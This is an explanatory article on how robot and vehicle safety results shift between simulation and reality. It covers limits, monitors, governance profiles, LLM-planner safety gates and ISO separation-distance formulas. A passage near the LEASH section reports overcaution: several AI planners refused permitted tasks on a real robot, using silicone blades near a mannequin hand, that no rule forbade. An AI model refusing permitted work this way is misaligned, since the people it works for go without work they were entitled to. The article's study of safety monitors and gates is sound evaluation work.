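# The sim-to-real gap in safety evaluation of robots and automated vehicles

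## What does a simulated safety test measure, and what changes in the real world?

The sim-to-real gap, or reality gap, is the difference between how a robot or automated vehicle behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the corresponding real situation. Before letting these machines move near people, engineers commonly test them in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine, its sensors and its surroundings behave. Some of these tests provide evidence about safety, such as whether the machine keeps its distance, stays below a given speed, or presses too hard on what it touches.

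*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that researchers use "reality gap", "fidelity", "realism", "sim2real" and "validity" in overlapping ways. It uses "fidelity" to mean how accurately a model represents chosen properties of the real system, and "realism" to mean a looser resemblance to real scenes or behaviour. A vehicle can pass tests in a simulator that scores well on both and still fail on the road.

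### One test from start to finish

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary walking-tour videos to simulate a mobile robot's encounters with people. The robot's policy, the learned or programmed rule that chooses its actions, runs ten times a second. It receives a map of the walkable ground around the robot, the positions and velocities of up to 20 people within 10 m, the goal's location, and its own previous command. It returns a forward speed and a turning rate. The simulator then moves the robot for a tenth of a second, moves the people along the paths they took in the video, and checks whether the robot's 0.7 by 0.5 m rectangular footprint touches anyone.

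A run like this leaves a record: the distance *d* to the nearest person at every time step *t*, the robot's speed, and for a robot arm the contact force. To turn the record into a safety result, somebody has to choose a limit, meaning a number that the motion may not exceed or fall below, and a way of applying it. The plainest way looks at the worst moment:

$$\text{pass if } \min_t d_t \ge d_{\min}, \text{ otherwise fail}$$

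The verdict of a test is pass or fail. The violation rate, measured over many runs, is the share in which the robot breaks at least one safety rule.

The same motion can pass or fail depending on how a limit is applied. *SONG* (2026), a photorealistic simulator for robots among pedestrians, measures the share of time steps in which the robot stays at least 0.5 m from the nearest simulated person. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) calls this kind of measure personal space compliance and lists the minimum distance to a human separately. A hypothetical robot that spends 0.6 seconds of a 30-second run 0.2 m from somebody's legs, and the rest at least 0.5 m from everyone, would score 98% on personal space compliance but would fail a rule against ever coming closer than 0.5 m.

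*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes one test that fails a trial when the contact force exceeds 30 newtons for three consecutive steps. Under this rule, a spike that lasts only two steps does not fail the trial, however high the force.

The recorded quantity may also miss part of what people mean by safe. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni et al., 2026) staged the corridor encounter with a real wheeled robot, capped at 0.6 m/s, and a volunteer walking towards it on the right-hand side. The widely used Dynamic Window Approach controller reached its goal without a collision in all five runs, but participants rated its safety at 1.4 out of 5. A version with an added cost for disturbing people kept almost the same average distance from them (1.88 m against 1.87 m) but was rated 2.8. With five runs per controller, these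 ratings show tendencies at best, but neither the collision count nor the average distance would have predicted them.

### The world changes, and so may the rules

When a robot leaves the simulator, it encounters real physics, sensors, timing and people. Its profile may also change. A profile is the set of limits, approvals and monitoring rules in force in one setting, such as a simulation, a real robot in a closed area, or a space shared with people. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an action permissible in simulation may be unsafe on a real robot, or may need approval where people are present. A safety verdict depends on how the robot moves in its environment and on the limits its profile sets for that motion, so a change in either can turn a pass into a fail.

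The term "sim-to-real gap" normally covers only the world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give a formal version. For the physics it reads

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim M_r}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

Here *s* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* is the action taken, and *T* gives the probabilities of what happens next. *D* measures how far the simulated probabilities lie from the real ones, and the formula averages that difference over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. A matching formula for perception compares simulated and real sensor readings. Aljalbout and colleagues keep both apart from the performance gap, which concerns one particular policy π:

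$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

where *J* is the policy's expected score. The two kinds of gap can come apart: a robust policy may score equally well in a simulator with poor physics. For safety both formulas have a weakness. They work with averages, and a safety verdict often turns on the worst half-second. They also score simulation and reality by the same yardstick, so a change of limits does not appear in them at all.

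Several things change when the robot moves from a simulated corridor to a real one. A simulated motor usually delivers the commanded torque at once, while a real motor lags and weakens as the battery voltage drops, so the real robot may brake later. The simulator also stores the approaching person's position as a number, whereas Wang and colleagues' real robot had to estimate it from a camera and a laser scanner. It began tracking a person only when both sensors detected them.

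Timing is easy to overlook because a simulator can pause the simulated world while the policy computes. Trepella and colleagues left a popular learned policy out of their tests because the robot's onboard computer could run it only once every two seconds, compared with 20 times a second for the controllers they kept. At 0.6 m/s, a robot travels 3 cm between commands at the faster rate and 1.2 m at the slower one.

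Simulated tests also depend on assumptions about how pedestrians behave. Many simulators use a social-force model, in which notional forces pull each pedestrian towards a goal and push them away from obstacles and from one another. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), the simulated people cannot see the robot during training but can see it during testing. The pedestrians therefore do some of the avoiding in the test, which a real person looking at a phone would not do. To measure how much the choice of pedestrian model matters for training, Wang and colleagues trained one policy design with three kinds of simulated pedestrian, then ran all three versions through the same 160 scenarios in a separate simulator. The version trained on replayed human paths hit a pedestrian in 13.8% of scenarios, compared with 20.0% for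 the version trained with a learned motion model and 39.4% for the version trained with social-force pedestrians.

One experiment can also mix real and simulated parts. The robot in *RESONATE* moved among real people but received their positions, accurate to millimetres, from ten motion-capture cameras, so those runs provide little evidence of whether a robot would have noticed the people by itself. To handle such mixtures, Lambertenghi and colleagues record what is real and what is simulated in each of six parts of a driving test, including the road, the other road users, the steering and the control computer.

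The rules also changed between simulation and the real trials for Wang and colleagues' four-legged robot. In simulation, the policy could command up to 1.3 m/s and averaged 1.28 m/s, but the real robot was limited to 0.5 m/s. Failure meant touching a person's outline in the simulator, but coming within 0.3 m of a person in the real trials. The policy passed 19 of 20 real trials. Wang and colleagues attribute the one failure to the lower speed limit, usually considered a safeguard, because it left the robot too little time to get out of an approaching person's path. Covering 0.75 m, for example, takes about 0.6 seconds at 1.28 m/s and 1.5 seconds at 0.5 m/s.

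The simulated success rate of 92.6% and the real rate of 95% can't be compared directly, because the two tests differed in their physics, speed limit, pass rule and encounters. The real rate also comes from only 20 trials, which are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

Whether a speed cap counts as part of the world or part of the rules is partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues call theirs a hardware limit. Aljalbout and colleagues list safety mechanisms such as virtual walls (software boundaries that a robot may not cross) as a source of the reality gap, because laboratories often install them on the real robot but leave them out of the simulator. The distinction is still useful because engineers can copy a speed cap or a virtual wall into the simulator, but can only approximate a floor's friction or a stranger's habits.

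### False confidence and false alarms

A simulated test can give false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, or a false alarm, where it fails in simulation but not in reality. False confidence arises when the simulated conditions are easier than the real ones, for example because the floor has more grip or pedestrians step aside.

Wang and colleagues sent a virtual robot along the exact route walked by the person who filmed each video, and only 72% of these routes satisfied the simulator's collision rules. The simulator may have been right to reject some of the other 28%, since a robot 0.7 m long needs more room than a pedestrian, but some were probably false alarms caused by errors in the reconstructed scene.

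Lambertenghi and colleagues describe the consequences of each error without ranking them. After false alarms, engineers investigate faults that exist only in the simulator, while false confidence leaves real faults undiscovered. For safety, false confidence is clearly worse. An engineer can expose a false alarm by trying to reproduce the failure on hardware, which takes some working time. When a test gives false confidence, nobody has a reason to look for the fault, so it may first appear when a person is in the corridor.

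False alarms still matter because the obvious response to them is more caution, which can make collisions more likely. When Wang and colleagues added a training penalty for coming within 1.2 m of people, collisions with pedestrians in their simulator rose from 4.4% to 11.5%.

A simulator can produce false alarms and false confidence even when its violation rate matches the real one. Suppose a robot fails 5 of 100 encounters in simulation and 5 of the same 100 in reality. If the failures fall on entirely different encounters, the simulator has made five errors of each kind. The absolute value of the performance gap is also the same whether the simulator underestimates or overestimates performance. How often simulated and real verdicts agree has to be measured, and the results differ between robot arms and road vehicles.

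### Why engineers simulate anyway

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, with statistical confidence, would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving on real roads. A software change can then require new evidence, and the testing exposes other road users to the failures it is meant to find. A simulator can repeat a rare situation, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, as often as needed without injuring anyone.

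Research on robots among pedestrians faces the same constraint. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) describes a collection of 4,427 robot trajectories, of which 182 are real. It attributes the small number of real trajectories partly to cost and partly to ethics, because researchers can acquire examples of dangerous robot behaviour only in simulation.

Simulation is also much faster than physical testing. Wang and colleagues' simulator computes about 1,000 steps per second on one graphics card, and each step covers a tenth of a second, so a 26-hour training run contains about 116 days of robot motion. Trepella and colleagues needed 30 volunteers and a room full of cameras for 320 physical runs, or five for each combination of controller and scenario. Even if a controller passes all five runs in a scenario, its true failure rate there could be as high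 as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

Only about half of the works covered in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of learned navigation methods, include a trial on a physical robot.

### Finishing the task and finishing it safely

Researchers who move from simulation to hardware usually report first whether the robot can still do its job. Kim and colleagues argue that this is poor evidence about safety, because a policy whose skill carries over to the real world "may still transfer an invalid safety assumption". The robot may place an object accurately but exceed its force limits, avoid collisions but lose the margin it needs to recover from a mistake, or succeed at the task while its safety interventions come too late.

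Task success usually depends only on the end state, such as the box being on the shelf or the robot being at the goal. Safety depends on everything that happens along the way, including things the task doesn't specify, such as how hard the robot pushes the box. If the real shelf has more friction than the simulated one, a policy may push harder and still succeed, and the success rate will not change. Kim and colleagues consider contact tasks especially vulnerable to this problem, because a small error in simulated friction, touch sensing or force control can make a correct action hazardous. They therefore want test records to separate four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. A robot that detects a problem and stops without causing damage, for example, has failed safely. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, similarly uses "safe success" as its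 main score.

*OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulator that tracks damage to objects, supplies numbers from a real arm. Its authors trained two kinds of policy in simulation, one with information about damage and one without, and ran each on hardware for 20 trials, half of them shelving a cereal box and half pouring water. The reported percentages translate into the following counts, if every completed trial was either safe or unsafe:

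| Outcome on the real arm | Trained without damage information | Trained with damage information |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1 | 13 |
| Unsafe success | 13 | 2 |
| Safe failure | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe failure | 2 | 1 |

The two policies completed the task at nearly the same rate, in 14 and 15 out of 20 trials, but only one of the first policy's 14 completions was free of visible damage, spills or unsafe contact, compared with 13 of the second's 15. There were few trials, and safety was judged by observation because the simulator's damage score has no direct counterpart on hardware.

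The result also does not fully support the claim by Kim and colleagues. It shows that completing a task on hardware is weak evidence of completing it safely, and it suggests that safety training in simulation can carry over to hardware. But they worry more specifically that a policy that stays within its limits in simulation may break them on the real machine. Testing that requires scoring the same policy against the same limits in both settings.

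## How do the rules differ between simulation, real robots and spaces shared with people?

Developers often set different limits for simulated and real robots, which makes the results harder to compare. A strict force limit would mostly slow down work in simulation, where a gripper that squeezes a glass too hard breaks nothing, but a real gripper can shatter the glass or crush a finger. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues give each setting its own profile in the robot's software, and a separate software layer checks every requested action against the active profile. They call the difference in acceptable rules between settings the "governance gap", and note that techniques for coping with real physics and real cameras do not close it.

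### Four profiles and a formula

The four profiles differ as follows:

- Simulation: relaxed force limits, no human approval, and wide latitude for the robot to recover from its own mistakes.
- Real robot: stricter motion limits, further limits that protect the hardware, and a requirement that the robot can roll back, meaning return to an earlier safe state.
- Human-shared: approval for certain actions, restricted movement zones, and a greater readiness to interrupt the robot.
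- Testing: extra logging, compulsory audit records, and trials of the rollback procedure itself.

The same rule can mean different things in different settings. When a rule calls for rollback, a simulator can restore any earlier moment exactly. A real robot arm has to move back to a safe position instead, which does not undo effects such as a spilled drink.

The active rules do not depend on the setting alone. Qin and colleagues write them as

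$$\Pi_t = \Pi(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{H})$$

where Π*ₜ* is the set of rules in force at time *t*, 𝓔 is the environment profile, 𝓞 stands for the organisation's own rules, and 𝓗 describes what authority people have over the robot. A person may have to approve each action beforehand or only the high-risk ones, may be able to interrupt at any time or take over the controls, or may only review the record afterwards. Two sites can therefore run the same human-shared profile under different rules, for example because a hospital forbids its robots to carry anything over a bed. A statement that a robot passed "under the human-shared profile" leaves two of the three inputs open.

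Qin and colleagues also describe the profiles only in words and give no speed or force values for any of them.

### One grasp request under each profile

The agent, the program that interprets a task and picks the next action, cannot move the arm itself, so it sends a request. An admission check determines whether this kind of action exists, has the necessary permissions and may run in the current setting. Qin and colleagues' sample entry for grasping gives it a medium risk level, lists releasing the object and retracting the arm as its rollback, and permits it either in simulation or on a real robot with a guard active. Another check then compares the details of the request, such as speed, force, location and number of retries, with the profile. This check can allow, modify or deny the request, or escalate it to a person.

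Suppose the agent asks to grasp a glass, moving at 0.6 m/s and closing the gripper with 40 newtons. Suppose also that the simulation profile permits 1 m/s and 60 newtons, while the real-robot and human-shared profiles permit 0.25 m/s and 20 newtons. With these invented limits, each of the four outcomes could arise like this:

| Profile | Allow | Modify | Deny | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The grasp runs as requested | The check cuts a request for 80 newtons to 60 | The glass is on a list of restricted objects | Does not arise, since this profile requires no approval |
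| Real robot | Only a request already within 0.25 m/s and 20 newtons runs unchanged | The check cuts the speed to 0.25 m/s and the force to 20 newtons | The arm has used up its permitted retries | An earlier attempt failed and the glass is fragile, so a person must confirm |
| Human-shared | Somebody has approved the grasp, and it is within the limits | The check lowers speed and force as on the real robot | The glass stands in a restricted zone | Nobody has approved the grasp yet |

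Under the testing profile, the answer would depend on the limits the engineers load, and the software would save every request, decision and intervention.

When a safety check refuses an action that the robot's controller requested, the robot does not carry it out, and the action is called a blocked proposal. A modified action is easier to overlook because the robot still grasps the glass. However, it uses a motion that its policy did not output and may never have been trained on, and at 20 newtons the glass might slip.

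In Qin and colleagues' example, a robot fetching an object from a shared workspace gets a "modify" decision, so it grasps the object with less force and at a lower speed. In a separate experiment on approvals, however, they hold back medium-risk actions in shared spaces, including grasping, until a person agrees. The same grasp could therefore end in "modify" or "escalate", depending on which part of the paper an engineer follows. Anyone adopting the profile would have to decide which applies before a pass under it had a definite meaning.

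The profile still applies after the grasp begins. A monitor, which Qin and colleagues call the execution watcher, checks the robot's behaviour against the rules while the robot moves. In their example, when a person walks up to the robot, the software pauses the grasp and hands the decision to a human supervisor. The robot resumes once the person has left. The consequences of a failure also depend on the setting. A simulated robot that drops something may try again, whereas a real one holding a fragile object may have to stop and wait for confirmation.

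### What happened in 1,000 simulated trials

Qin and colleagues tested the system in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using an arm on a moving base. They ran 1,000 trials, each with one of six kinds of action and one of the four profiles chosen at random. In half of the trials, the agent attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone or acting without permission. The checks intercepted 96.2% of these attempts, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across five batches of trials, and refused no legitimate requests.

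Rules that depend on context account for much of the 96.2% interception rate. A version with fixed rules intercepted only 59.5% of unauthorised actions, because it missed violations such as forbidden-zone entry and missing approval. Two systems modelled on earlier work, which screen actions only before they start, also reached 96.2% because they applied the same rules. The 17 unauthorised actions that were not intercepted included some requested outside the profile that permitted them, an error that profiles should prevent. Qin and colleagues attribute the absence of false refusals to the clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions in their simulator, and expect some false refusals in real use.

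The other half of the trials began with a permitted action and then introduced a violation: too much force, too much speed, too many retries, an action that ended without its intended result, entry into a forbidden zone, or a person coming too close. Without any checks, the robot carried on unsafely after every violation, but with the full system the rate fell to 22.2%.

That fall depends on how many violations the monitor noticed, and Qin and colleagues had set this in advance. Each profile came with a sensitivity, the probability that the monitor detects a violation when one occurs. The simulation profile had 0.3 and the testing profile 0.5. The human-shared profile was the only one above 0.7, so it must have had 0.9, which leaves 0.7 for the real robot. As each profile was equally likely, the expected detection rate was

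$$0.25 \times (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.60$$

and the observed rate was 0.613. This agreement checks the model's arithmetic. It doesn't measure a monitor, because the simulated monitor had no camera that could lose sight of a person and no force sensor that could drift. The program in effect tossed a weighted coin.

Qin and colleagues explain the small excess over 0.60 by the monitor's repeated chances to notice a violation that persists. If each check is independent, a monitor with sensitivity *s* notices a violation within *k* checks with probability

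$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

If its misses are independent, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.3 has a 66% chance of detecting a hazard at least once in three checks and a 97% chance in ten. Real monitors may do much worse, since the causes of their misses tend to persist. If the robot's own arm blocks a camera's view of somebody's hand, the camera will probably miss the hand at the next check too.

Even the arithmetic fits less well than the two figures suggest. Detection ranged from 75.8% for actions that ended without their intended result to 24.8% for people coming too close, and the average landed near 0.60 partly because high and low rates cancelled out. Qin and colleagues also repeated the trials with one sensitivity for all profiles. At 0.6, the monitor detected 46.9% of violations, well short of 60%. These repeat trials also raise a question about how the paper counts unsafe continuation. The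 last column below is what remains after subtracting the two reported rates from 100%:

| Preset sensitivity | Detected | Continued unsafely | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.4 | 31.8% | 47.8% | 20.4% |
| 0.6 | 46.9% | 32.7% | 20.4% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% | 3.6% |
| 1.0 | 96.4% | 0% | 3.6% |

With its sensitivity set to zero, the monitor detected nothing, so the unsafe continuation rate should have been 100%. It was 79.6%, which leaves 20.4% of violations counted neither as detected nor as unsafe continuation. This uncounted share drops by 16.8 percentage points between sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.8. One in six violations was a person coming too close, and the monitor checks for people only when its sensitivity exceeds 0.7, so below that threshold these violations are probably left out of both counts. In the main trials, 16.5% of violations are also missing from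 both counts. The headline figure of 22.2% therefore probably excludes most of the cases in which a person came too close to the robot.

The detection rate for people was low because only about a quarter of the trials used the human-shared profile, and in the rest the monitor ignored people by design. Qin and colleagues call this a matter of calibration, but under the real-robot profile the monitor would also ignore somebody who walked into an area that was supposed to be empty. They suggest either raising the sensitivity everywhere, which would cause more false alarms, or raising it when people are likely to be around.

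Only the stricter profiles require rollback and human approval of high-risk requests. Rollback succeeded in 53.3% of cases, partly because some actions, such as inspecting an area, have nothing to reverse. The approval gate stopped every high-risk request that lacked approval, but a random number generator made the approval decisions, so the test does not show whether people would approve the right requests.

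All of these trials took place in the same simulator, and the "real-restricted" profile was a set of rules applied to a simulated arm. The study's plan includes adaptation across environments, but Qin and colleagues leave that experiment and trials on a physical robot to future work. They don't break down the main results by profile, and they list the artificial violations, the single type of robot and the narrow range of tasks as limitations. In simulation, the checks took less than a microsecond before each action, but messages between programs on a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call.

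### Do stricter profiles lead to different decisions?

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared profiles directly in *Governed Capability Evolution*, but for the different decision of whether a robot may adopt a new version of one of its skills. Checking actions one at a time can miss a bad version. In their example, an updated grasp uses 40% more force and skips an alignment check, yet every grasp stays below the hard force limit. The software therefore tests each new version in several stages before letting it take control.

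The experiment used a simulated arm and three profiles. The simulation profile had relaxed limits and required no approval. A strict profile, standing in for a real robot, had tighter limits on motion and retries and tolerated fewer anomalies. The human-shared profile added approval for high-risk actions and penalised unsafe continuation more heavily. The averages over five runs were:

| Profile | Faulty versions caught | Rate labelled "false accepts" | Task success |
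|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 100% | 54.4% | 77.3% |
| Strict | 100% | 58.9% | 75.7% |
| Human-shared | 100% | 64.4% | 75.4% |

The middle column seems to show the share of harmless versions that each profile rejected. It cannot show false accepts, which the paper defines as faulty versions that the software activates by mistake, because no profile can catch every faulty version while accepting more than half of them. Qin and colleagues also describe the rising figures as stricter profiles rejecting more candidates, including harmless ones. The figures correspond to 49, 53 and 58 out of 90, which fits this reading if the experiment used the same pool as their screening test. That test had 18 harmless and 24 faulty versions per run, so five runs would include 90 harmless versions.

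The experiment cannot show whether stricter profiles catch more faulty versions, because the simulation profile already caught them all. The stricter profiles only rejected more harmless updates, with the human-shared profile rejecting nine more out of 90 than the simulation profile. The two-point difference in task success is about as large as the variation between runs. It is also puzzling that the screening test, which used candidates from the same families, rejected no harmless versions and caught only 75% of the faulty ones. The cross-profile results suggest that the software applies different thresholds in different settings, but they are weak evidence about whether those thresholds are well chosen.

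### The case for separate profiles, and the price

The practical argument for a relaxed simulation profile is strong. A policy that learns by trial and error has to fail many times, and failure in a simulator hurts nobody. Simulation would also lose its speed advantage if a person had to approve each risky move.

Keeping the rules outside the agent also lets engineers use one agent in several settings. When a robot moves from a closed laboratory to a kitchen, they change its profile but not its policy. Qin and colleagues add that such rules are easier to inspect, and that after an accident investigators can tell whether the cause was a bad plan, a badly executed action or an unsuitable rule. The arrangement works best when the agent requests separate, named actions such as "grasp this object". Many newer policies instead turn camera images directly into continuous motion, so the limits have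 to apply to the speed of the arm or the space in which it may move. In both cases, the protection is limited by the quality of the rules.

Separate profiles complicate evaluation. The 40-newton grasp in the example above passes under the simulation profile but exceeds the real robot's limit, even if the real gripper behaves exactly like the simulated one. If the software cuts the force to 20 newtons, the grasp complies, but nobody has tested whether it still works. Wang and colleagues' four-legged robot had a similar problem when its lower speed limit in the real world left it too little time to get out of somebody's way.

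Different sensitivities can also distort the records. If a robot commits 100 violations and the monitor has one independent chance to detect each of them, it will log about 30 at a sensitivity of 0.3 and about 90 at 0.9. The robot would seem three times as dangerous in the shared space even though it behaved identically. A clean log from the simulation profile may only mean that the monitor missed violations, since that profile is less sensitive and does not check for violations involving people at all. In a simulator, engineers can avoid this distortion by counting violations from the simulator's own complete record of positions and forces, but a physical robot has no such record.

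Engineers can still use the relaxed profile. Because a profile is only a set of data, they can train a robot under relaxed rules and then test it under the strict ones in the same simulator. This also lets them separate the effect of the rules from that of the physics.

### LEASH: one set of thresholds in both settings

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the checks largely the same in simulation and on the physical robot. It tested robot arms controlled by general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which choose the arm's next action from camera images. LEASH adds three gates, which check the task, each proposed action, and any gripper opening or pouring during a longer action. At each gate, a fast decision model scores the proposal's safety from 0 to 1, and the gate lets it through if the score exceeds a threshold. The thresholds were 0.5 for tasks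 and actions and 0.3 for releasing and pouring in both settings.

It is less certain that the written rules were also identical. The gates and the controlling model, or planner, share 13 rules, such as keeping electrical devices out of liquids and dangerous edges away from people. Zhu and colleagues print the "final version" from the physical robot and do not state that the simulated runs used exactly the same wording. They also say that users can adapt the rules to their own surroundings. None of the 13 rules contains a speed, force or distance, so they could supplement numerical limits but not replace them.

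Human authority also stayed constant. Whenever a planner asked for permission, it received the same reply granting it. This reply could not overrule a gate, and the rules state that a user's approval does not override a hard safety constraint. Approval therefore has less power here than in Qin and colleagues' human-shared profile, where it can release an action the software is holding back.

Three planners went through the tests in both settings, with and without LEASH. Each simulated figure comes from 276 runs on 92 tasks and each physical one from 13 runs on 13 tasks. Harm includes situations that would probably have caused damage, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand:

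| Planner | Harm in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harm on the physical robot, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% and 0% | 2 of 13 and 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% and 1.4% | 5 of 13 and 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% and 5.8% | 2 of 13 and 0 of 13 |

Harm fell in both settings for all three, which suggests that the same checks can be useful in both. The rates cannot be compared directly between settings, because the arms, many of the objects and the mix of tasks differed. Thirteen harmless runs are also compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%, if they are treated as independent trials of equal difficulty.

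The task gate used the same thresholds in simulation and on the physical robot, but it was right less often on the robot. In simulation, it made the right decision on 81.2% of instructions with either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol as the planner. On the robot, it was right on 73.3% with GPT-6 Astra and 66.7% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Zhu and colleagues suspect that poorer images from their real cameras caused the drop. This is plausible, but the robot figures correspond to 11 and 10 correct decisions out of 15, so chance could account for much of the difference.

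The clearest difference between the settings was that GPT-6 Astra handled blades near a person in simulation but refused to on a real robot, where the person was a mannequin and the blades were silicone. In simulation, without LEASH, it safely moved a knife or another hazardous object, such as a dumbbell, around a person's forearm in 16 of 18 runs, and handed over a knife or similar tool in 14 of 18. On the real robot, it declined to move a cleaver around a hand or place a small knife beside one, and so did Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. None of the four moved the robot's arm. When the experimenters replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, keeping the same cameras and calibration, the same models started work at once. No rule written for the experiment required the refusals. Zhu and colleagues call this difference the Human-Presence Gap and suspect that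 safety rules built into the models cause it. Each physical task had only one run per model and condition, and Gemini 4 Argon had completed none of the simulated handovers either, but the pattern held across four models from three companies.

These models seem to apply their own human-shared profile when they see what looks like a real person. This also affects how to interpret the physical results. With LEASH, each of the four models safely completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks and caused no harm. The other two tasks, involving the cleaver and the knife, were the only ones that required the arm to finish a job close to a hand. The robots caused no harm in those two because they declined or gave up, so the results don't show whether they could have done the work safely.

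## How are speed and force limits near people calculated?

For industrial robots, engineers can take the numerical limits that a profile needs from ISO 10218, the safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization. It provides two main ways for a moving robot to share space with people:

- Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away, or slow enough, to stop before contact. The limit is a distance.
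- Power and force limiting permits contact as long as force and pressure stay below limits set for each body region. Engineers convert these limits into a top speed.

The standard covers factory robots and excludes service robots that deal with the public, such as the corridor robots tested by Trepella and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Researchers who test service robots have to choose their own limits, such as the 0.3 m that Wang and colleagues used in their real trials.

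### Where the two methods stand since 2025

From 2016 until 2025, the details of both methods were in a separate document, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new texts and found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of the specification. The formula for the separation distance is now in a normative annex, which is binding, while the force and pressure limits for 29 body regions are in an informative annex, which offers guidance. In practice, an integrator, the company that builds a robot into a workplace, can hardly ignore these limits, because the binding text refers to them and requires measurements of contact force and pressure.

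The new edition kept the same numerical limits. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the force-limiting method also carried over unchanged, so older research based on ISO/TS 15066 still applies. The new edition dropped the term "collaborative robot", and only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can now count as collaborative. For example, an arm that is acceptable with a padded gripper may be unacceptable with a blade.

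The standard also contains an older and simpler method of limiting speed near people. It applies in manual mode, when an operator standing close to the arm controls it directly, for example to teach it a new movement. Hartmann and colleagues give the maximum for reduced speed as 250 mm/s. This limit is fixed, whereas the other two methods derive their limits from the robot, the sensors and the person. A faster manual mode is available for checking programs but not for production, and the operator must hold an enabling switch while using it.

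### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest distance between robot and person at which the robot can still stop before contact. Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, give it as

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The terms are:

- $v_h(T_r + T_s)$, the distance the person covers while the robot reacts (for a time $T_r$) and then stops (for a time $T_s$). If no sensor measures the person's speed $v_h$, the formula uses 1.6 m/s.
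- $v_r T_r$, the distance the robot covers at speed $v_r$ before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$, the robot's stopping distance once it brakes.
- $C$, the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$, the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

The first two products assume constant speeds. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, write the person's share in its general form:

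$$S_h = \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_h(t)\,dt$$

Somebody who breaks into a run while the robot is stopping covers more ground than the simple product allows.

Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculate an example separation distance for the UR10e, a common industrial arm. The robot moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 ms and stops within 100 ms and 50 mm. The distance is 0.236 m, excluding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. In the second column below, only the reaction time changes, from 4 to 100 ms. The third column comes from *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019), which calculates the distance for a KUKA arm in a shared workspace.

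| | UR10e, 4 ms reaction | UR10e, 100 ms reaction | KUKA arm, 100 ms reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 0.166 m | 0.32 m | 0.85 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.02 m | 0.50 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.22 m |
| Total | 0.236 m | 0.87 m | 1.17 m |

An extra 96 ms of delay almost quadruples the UR10e's distance because the person and the robot both keep moving during that time. They approach each other at a combined 6.6 m/s, so each additional millisecond adds 6.6 mm.

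In a simulator that pauses while the policy computes, the reaction time may be only a few milliseconds. An engineer who uses that delay would set the limit at 0.236 m, and the simulated robot would stop in time. If the real system needs 100 ms to react and receives the stop signal when the person is 0.236 m away, the robot and person would collide after about 36 ms, with the robot still at full speed because it has not begun to brake. More simulated trials would not reveal the error, since every run would contain the same short delay.

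The 4 ms in the published example is two cycles of the robot's control loop, which leaves no time for a camera or scanner to detect the person. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) defines $T_r$ as the reaction time of the system. That definition is safer because the person keeps walking while the sensor and its software work. Svarny and colleagues give the KUKA arm's reaction time as 0.1 s from the software's stop command. This excludes any time their camera and body-tracking software needed beforehand, and another 0.1 s would add 0.26 m to the required separation distance.

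The stopping distance in the UR10e example also looks too short. A robot that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 ms travels 0.25 m, not 0.05 m. With that correction, the two UR10e totals become about 0.44 m and 1.07 m.

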